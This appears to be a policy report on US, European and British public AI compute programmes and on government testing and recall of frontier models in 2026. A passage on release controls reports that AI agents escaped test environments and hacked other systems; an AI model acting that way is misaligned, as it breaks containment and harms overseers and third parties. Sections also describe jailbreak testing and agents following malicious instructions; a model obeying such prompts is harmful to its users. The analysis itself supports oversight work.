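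Even a good measure of research productivity would not show how much of any gain the Genesis Mission caused. Scientists already use commercial AI models, so American research could become twice as productive by 2035 even if the mission made little difference.

DOE is building a shared platform that connects supercomputers, datasets, AI models and laboratory equipment. In materials research, for example, a model might suggest a new alloy, which a robotic laboratory would make and test. The model would use the results to choose the next alloy. If each round takes a day instead of a month, the team can try about 30 times as many alloys, provided the model's suggestions are good and the robots can make them.

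The platform is supposed to help with national challenges ranging from childhood cancer to nuclear weapons components. DOE announced 26 of them in February 2026. By July there were 33, and 20 federal agencies had joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, written by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, before the July expansion, argued that 26 challenges were too many. The Manhattan Project had one goal, and DOE had not decided whether its priority was the challenges or the platform. DOE's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

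The experience of the 1980s supports only part of this criticism. Strategic Computing got into trouble because its parts had to work together, whereas a failed project on water forecasting would not harm one on fusion. Spreading money over many separate projects is therefore fairly safe, but it makes the mission hard to judge, since officials can always point to a few successes among 33 challenges. The think tank's better suggestion was to set numerical targets, as DOE did for nuclear energy, where it aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half.

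Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, objected that the founding order implicitly played down all basic science. The order named six priority fields: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. DOE has been more flexible in practice. In October 2026 it chose a project led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the theory of fundamental particles, and another on running particle accelerators.

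### What the $5 billion consists of

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and DOE named the first 278 projects it had selected through an open competition. The projects account for only a small part of the $5 billion. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest award was $60 million for nuclear energy, about a fifth of the total for all 278, so the total was about $300 million.

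| Announcement | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | DOE, mostly from existing budgets |
| 278 projects, July 2026 | About $300 million | DOE, mostly from existing budgets |
| Federal commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | About 20 agencies, partly from budgets Congress had not approved |
| 12 larger projects, October 2026 | $159 million | DOE |
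| Company contributions by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | AI tools, computing credits and other help |

Some of these amounts probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

Most of the 278 awards are small, with a standard first-phase grant of $500,000 to $750,000, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Many more companies take part as partners. DOE said it still had to negotiate with the winners and could withdraw any of the awards.

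The 12 projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) average about $13 million. One team is to build a computer model of a fusion device so that its engineers can test ways of running it. Another is to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size to give AI models more training data.

The clearest new public money came from the 2025 budget law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. The Institute for Progress found that most of DOE's other early funding for the mission came from its regular budget.

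The other agencies' pledges are harder to classify. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, a year whose budget Congress had not passed. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets, and NASA's head estimated more than $100 million over several years. Together these pledges come to about $2.1 billion, less than half the $5 billion headline figure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. The agencies are also contributing datasets and research facilities, many of which they already had.

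Only a few hundred million dollars of the public money was clearly new, so calling the total a $5 billion investment is misleading. The rest may still be useful, since a shared platform could make existing research more productive.

### The companies' $2.4 billion

Eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission by October 2026. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the largest commitments as $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The Department of Energy had announced more than $800 million in July, which presumably included some of the same contributions.

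This is new support for scientists, but it isn't the same as $2.4 billion in cash. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, describes a typical offer in which Microsoft promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in help from its engineers. Suppose a company charges $3 for an hour on a chip that costs it $1 to run. A gift of a million hours counts as $3 million but costs the company $1 million, or less if the chips would have been idle. The gift may still be worth $3 million to a team that would have paid the full price.

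Companies also have commercial reasons to give credits, because researchers who write software for one company's chips or models may keep using them after the free credits run out. That is a reasonable exchange if DOE makes sure teams can move their data and programs elsewhere. The Institute for Progress recommended using these partnerships to let public scientists learn from industry, and warned against simply handing companies public funds, data or expertise.

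### Did the mission take money from other research?

Critics have accused the administration of funding Genesis at the expense of other science. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Critics of Genesis mix up two complaints, that it relabels existing work and that it takes money from other research. If a laboratory was already going to study the electricity grid with AI, and DOE now calls the work a Genesis project, the mission has added nothing, but nobody has lost a grant. If DOE moves money from a climate laboratory to the grid project, it has changed what scientists work on, and the climate laboratory has lost funding. Because the same dollar can't be both relabelled and diverted, critics who say that Genesis is mostly a new name for old work can't also blame that work for taking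 money from other research.

The Institute for Progress found that the original 26 challenges came largely from existing projects at the national laboratories, which is good evidence of relabelling. Some diversion is also likely. DOE held an open competition and paid for much of it out of a largely fixed budget, so some winners probably got money that would otherwise have gone to other fields. But all the DOE awards in the table total less than $800 million, some of it spread over three years. DOE's Office of Science, which pays for much of American physics, spends about $8.2 billion a year. Even if every dollar had come from that office's spending on unrelated research, the loss would have been less than a tenth of one year's budget.

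The president proposed much larger cuts for 2027. The administration wanted to cut the Office of Science's budget by 13 percent, including a 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. It also wanted to reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That one-year cut would nearly equal the whole federal commitment to Genesis.

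Congress had not agreed to these cuts. A House committee proposed a 1 percent increase for the Office of Science, and the government was still running on 2026 budgets at the end of November. But agencies can delay grants that Congress has funded. In July, members of the House Science Committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he didn't know the details. The delays hurt researchers whether or not any of the money went to Genesis.

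Some of the evidence against the administration is weaker. Liu quotes a University of North Carolina researcher whose department had limited its recruitment for lack of funds, but the limits began in 2024, before Genesis or the proposed cuts.

Scientists also worried about the longer term. The journalist Adrian Cho reported that DOE's new office for AI and quantum computing might take over parts of the Office of Science, leaving the older office with the work the administration cared about least. By April 2026 DOE had not announced any such transfer.

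The administration requested $1.2 billion for the new office to spend on three AI supercomputers and quantum research. The money would have come from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy, so it would have been new to AI without adding to federal spending. Both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate committee instead proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027. Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and said a shortage of money was limiting it.

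### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has a simpler purpose than Genesis. It is meant to let American researchers and students use AI computing that their universities can't provide. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress didn't fund that plan, so NSF began a pilot a year later with existing federal computers and contributions from companies.

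Researchers apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) by describing their project and the computing it needs. If reviewers approve, the researchers get time on a university or government supercomputer, or credits with a commercial provider. NAIRR mostly matches researchers with computers owned by others and has no single large computer of its own. By August 2025, more than 400 research teams had received resources, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF then offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme permanently, which would pay for staff and software but not for a large stock of chips.

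In Liu's April 2026 article, an NSF representative called NAIRR and Genesis complementary and essential. Genesis favours teams working on the government's chosen problems, while NAIRR users can study almost anything, including why AI models fail. But NAIRR depends on NSF, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by more than half.

### European and British machines

The European Union runs a larger programme through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", each of which combines a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. Small companies can apply for free computing time. EuroHPC reviews requests for more than 50,000 chip-hours separately from smaller ones. Running 100 chips for three weeks uses about 50,000 chip-hours, which is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. By comparison, the Chinese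 company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024.

The planned "gigafactories" are meant to close that gap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It had received 76 expressions of interest by that June. It hoped to open the formal competition at the end of the year, but this was delayed into 2026. Companies would have to pay much of the cost and find customers, which gives them a reason to care about users. But a government may find it hard to refuse more help once it has backed such a large facility.

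Britain's AI Research Resource started with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Academics and smaller companies apply for time, and larger requests compete with each other. The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI and plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

Britain has had worse delays. In 2023 a Conservative government promised a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew the project's £800 million, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A year's delay can matter a great deal because AI chips improve so fast, though this delay also let Britain buy newer chips.

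| Machine or plan | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equinox, United States | 10,000 | Due to start in 2026 |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 | Planned |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Opened September 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | Opened July 2025 |
| Dawn, Britain | About 1,000 | Opened before Isambard-AI |
| Each European gigafactory | About 100,000 | Planned |

The chips differ in speed, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The American figures come from NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, in which a company executive also gives Solstice's speed as 5,000 exaflops. That is 5,000 billion billion operations a second, or 50 million billion for each chip. Chips reach such speeds only when they calculate with very short, imprecise numbers. These are good enough for many AI models but not for most scientific simulations, so the figure can't be compared with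 the ratings of older supercomputers.

These machines are large enough for serious AI research. If Isambard-AI's chips were no faster than DeepSeek's, the whole machine could have done the final training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about three weeks. But V3 dates from 2024, DeepSeek's figure for computing time leaves out its earlier experiments, and every other British user would have had to wait for the machine.

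### One dollar for every 180

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is nearly 180 times the $5 billion that US agencies have pledged to Genesis, and Anthropic is one of several companies making such commitments.

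The gap was much smaller in the 1980s. At its peak, Strategic Computing's annual spending was 2 to 3 percent of what IBM spent on research and engineering. If Anthropic spreads its commitments over ten years, it will spend about $90 billion a year. The $468 million in the Senate's draft for Genesis is about half of 1 percent of that.

This comparison makes public compute look less useful than it is. Anthropic needs most of its computing to serve customers and train ever larger models, while a biologist may need only a few dozen chips. A university group given 100 chips for 90 days would get 216,000 chip-hours, worth $432,000 at $2 an hour, which could be more than its whole research budget. Anthropic's commitments are also for future spending, and the company will have to earn or raise the money to meet them.

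Still, at this ratio a government can't expect to steer mainstream AI development by buying computers. Nvidia will design its next chips for the companies that buy millions of them, whatever DOE orders. DARPA had far more influence over Thinking Machines, which depended on government business. The Institute for Progress credits DOE with an important early role in using graphics chips for scientific computing, before private demand took off. DOE had more influence then because the market was smaller.

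Governments have more influence over things that companies can't easily buy, such as data. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Scientists had spent decades adding to the public collection, and DeepMind could not have recreated it quickly at any price. NSF's $100 million for scientific datasets could therefore do more for AI than the same amount spent on chips, if the agency chooses the right data.

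Governments can also pay for work without an obvious commercial customer, such as cleaning up nuclear waste or studying fundamental physics. They control classified data and can bring together the many organisations that run an electricity grid. And they can give computing time to people who want to check AI companies' claims, such as university groups that can't afford to run a large open model to test how it behaves.

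### What the record suggests for today's programmes

In the 1980s, shared services did better than projects that committed to one design. DARPA's chip service, MOSIS, stayed useful because its users decided what to make, while ICOT's machines were tied to one style of programming. By this standard, NAIRR and the smaller European allocations look like good investments. Genesis combines the two approaches. Its platform is a shared service, and DOE has avoided ICOT's worst mistake by buying commercial chips that run the same software as everyone else's.

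Even standard chips become outdated. If a given sum buys twice as much computing power every two years, a five-year-old machine has only about 18 percent of the power that the same money would now buy. DOE keeps its large computers for about that long, and its Frontier machine is due to run into a sixth year (Department of Energy, 2026). Old machines are still worth using if electricity isn't too expensive. But a government that announces one huge purchase and then neglects the budget for replacements will soon have outdated equipment. Renting some of the capacity, or buying part of it every year, would reduce this risk.

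The 1980s programmes also show how much depends on users. Genesis starts with an advantage because many of its researchers are users and proposed their own projects. DOE required applicants for the larger grants to include a company, which may help, but Alvey and ESPRIT had company partners too and still struggled to turn their research into products. A faster way to design reactors is of little use unless someone orders a reactor and regulators accept the design.

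Unlike DARPA and MITI in the 1980s, today's governments are mostly following a direction that companies chose and that already works. Genesis is therefore much less likely to end with machines that can't do what their sponsors promised, and more likely to pay for things that companies would have built anyway. For example, scientists at the national laboratories pioneered robotic laboratories for materials research, but start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised large sums to develop them.

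Quantum computing is the main exception. Through Genesis, DOE wants the world's first fault-tolerant quantum computer that is useful for science by 2028. A quantum computer uses quantum states to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary machine far too long, and a fault-tolerant one can correct its own frequent errors. Burt notes that many in the industry expect practical machines of this kind later this decade or early in the next, so 2028 is possible but optimistic. Like the planners of 1983, DOE has set a date for something engineers still have to work out how to build. If it misses the date, the damage should be limited, because most other Genesis projects use ordinary computers.

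### Results so far

Most of the early evidence comes from the people who run the programmes. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was making good progress, and DOE's announcements count projects, partners and applications. NSF counts the teams that have used NAIRR. These figures show that researchers want free computing time, but not what they have discovered with it. It is too early to expect many discoveries from Genesis, since DOE selected its first 278 projects only in July.

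Outside assessments have mostly covered plans and budgets. The Institute for Progress studied the Genesis Mission's goals before the projects began. The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI policy in 2024, before EuroHPC chose its first AI factories, and found that the Commission had coordinated poorly with member states and not tracked its investments well.

DOE has an unusually good opportunity to measure what difference its Genesis grants make. Its call for projects drew more applications than any other in the department's history, so many good teams must have narrowly missed getting a grant. Evaluators could compare the later work of those teams with that of the teams that narrowly succeeded. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference in their results after five years would be much better evidence of the programme's effect than a count of grants. Nobody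 could make such a comparison for Strategic Computing or Alvey. DOE would need to keep the reviewers' scores and start collecting data on both groups now.

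## Government AI safety bodies and control over model releases

Governments that can't outspend AI companies can still test the companies' models and delay or block their release. Governments didn't try this in the 1980s, when they funded AI development and companies could sell expert systems without official permission. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two of the world's most capable models within hours. It is much less clear that governments know enough about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability, to use this power well.

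### Testing by agreement

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, whom it could pay well above normal civil-service rates. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and started much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

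AISI's budget is about a thousandth of the $90 billion a year that Anthropic's spending commitments imply, but testing a model costs far less than building one. Testers mainly need skill and access to the model before its release.

Both institutes got that access by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let NIST test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for publishing the results and didn't include every leading company. The institutes also had no power to forbid a release.

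To test hacking ability, the testers put a model in a closed network and count how many tasks it completes, such as breaking into a computer. To test safeguards, they pose as criminals and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request that gets the model to help with something it should refuse. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers found jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests in every system they tried. But the time they needed to find one rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

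CAISI's best-known early publication compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, so its criticism of a Chinese competitor deserves some suspicion. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubted the result could run similar tests.

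AISI also funds research. Its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders, supports work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. At £100,000 per researcher per year, that would employ 50 researchers for three years, a noticeable addition to a small field. The funding also changes what people work on, which testing alone may not do.

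### From a voluntary order to a recall

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. By May the White House had drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with such models before other outsiders got them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June President Trump signed a 30-day version.

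Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to help select those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It would not necessarily delay a release, since a company can hand over a model while it prepares the launch. A 30-day delay would use up about a third of a three-month lead over Chinese models.

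Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used mandatory export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

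The order reportedly followed a jailbreak report that Amazon had given the administration. The risk-analysis firm RANE, in *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), adds that the White House was worried about China getting access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less serious danger. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specifics, and the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

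Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It also says that the US government and AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The government gave the public no evidence about the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing missed something serious or officials overreacted to something minor. The directive's wording covered foreign nationals, including AISI's own British testers.

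Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them. On 26 June, while they were still withdrawn, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", in a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

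CNBC reported later in July that the government was now also choosing who got early access to the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied in the same article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration approved private companies' releases.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not cover Meta or SpaceX. Exempting open models makes little sense for safety, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.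 It makes more sense as industrial policy, since American open models are well behind Chinese ones.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. Conner, a critic of the administration, worries that a president could use such a system to favour allies or punish enemies. The Defense Department had already been fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the action against the two models may have been legitimate. His main argument is based on timing, because OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's product off the market. Industry executives likewise told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

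Other observers made similar complaints. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules for doing so, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

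Courts may quickly stop a formal permit system that has no basis in a statute, as the legal journal Just Security had argued. The administration instead applied existing export controls to one company and made a request of the other, and both complied. A company that expects its newest model to be out of date within months has little reason to spend those months waiting for a court ruling.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the two or three leading companies but an exaggeration for the rest of the industry, at least while the exemptions last.

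### What is law and what is proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | Early access, if the company agrees |
| US export controls | In force | Bar foreign nationals from using a model |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August | Evaluate models, restrict sales, fine providers |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones |
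| MONITOR Act (US) | Proposed | Refuse approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Put evaluators inside companies, limit how fast capabilities grow |

The European Union has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

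The Commission may soon test the limits of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can act on a model that a company sells, but not on what the same model does in the company's internal tests.

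Of the proposals in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It came out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release, and overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

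Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it now sets no binding federal safety standards, and that neither it nor the two rival bills would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

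Any such regulator would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that mandatory pre-release checks work only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. It counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each company released four major models a year and each review took 30 days, the regulator would have one or two reviews under way at a time on average, which a body of AISI's size could probably manage.

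### What METR could see and the public could not

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave the best recent indication of how much outsiders can learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

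METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's progress on this index had sped up 1.9 times, but the figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

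Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so seeing it would not settle every argument.

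There is still some reason to trust METR's conclusion. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to do the work, and one team's reading of ambiguous data is a weak basis for national policy.

Anthropic's own reports show why outside review is useful. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from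 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

Lawmakers have had less success than METR. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked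 for a copy by 11 December. His argument is good, provided the committee can keep the material secure and find specialists to interpret it.

### Why blocking is easier than inventing

MITI spent eleven years trying to create a new kind of computer, while the Commerce Department removed two models from the market with one letter. A government can block a model without knowing how to build a better one, but it has to identify a serious danger and be able to act against the few companies that could cause it. Frontier developers are easy to find, and they need customers, chips and legal permission to trade.

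Blocking the right models is harder. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, the test will block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocks will be mistakes. A government might still accept this if the dangers are catastrophic and a block lasts only a few weeks while testers recheck the model. The mistakes are much harder to justify if blocks last for years or the company cannot appeal.

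Controls on release also don't cover what companies do with models before release. The acceleration METR studied took place inside Anthropic, partly with models that customers couldn't use. A government could delay every public launch by a month without slowing that research, and a company that can't sell a model yet may use more of its computing power internally. Officials who want to influence the pace of AI research would need information about internal use, which neither the June order nor the export controls require companies to provide.

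### Secrecy and the narrowing of safety

The June order covers models based on their hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service sees it as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. Treasury and the security agencies lead the work, while NIST is only consulted. If a model must pass the government's test to be released, companies have a strong reason to work on whatever the test measures. Under a classified hacking test, they could put less effort into problems such as a model deceiving its users or speeding up AI research beyond anyone's control.

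Secret tests are also hard to correct, because university researchers who haven't seen the questions can't point out that they measure the wrong thing. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments, because the American framework is unpublished. If they may not, AISI could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

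Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a working jailbreak helps criminals and a company can train its models on any test questions it has seen. Governments can keep the questions secret and still publish what kinds of danger they test for, how often models fail and who made the decision. The NSA also knows things about real attacks that a civilian institute may not. A focus on security doesn't have to crowd out other safety research. AISI started its Alignment Project five months after the British government took "Safety" out of its name.

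### Staff, incidents and outside review

DARPA lost the three people who had shaped Strategic Computing within two years of its start, and nobody formally checked at the end whether the program had kept its promises. Testing bodies are vulnerable to the same problems. AI companies will pay far more for their staff's skills, and staff who hope to join a company may be reluctant to fail its model. Better pay helps keep staff. Restrictions on joining a company soon after testing its model would help with the conflict of interest, but they might also discourage good people from applying.

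Companies have been slow to explain their failures. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that both had answered only in part. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. That seems right for serious incidents, because a company that reports a failure voluntarily takes the bad publicity alone, while its competitors learn from the report.

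Governments should report their own mistakes as well. An independent reviewer with access to Amazon's report, the pre-release tests and the Commerce Department's reasoning could determine whether Fable 5 was dangerous in June, and publish the answer without revealing the jailbreak. Other developers could learn from what the testers missed if the model was dangerous, and the officials who ordered its withdrawal could learn from their mistake before the next case if it wasn't.
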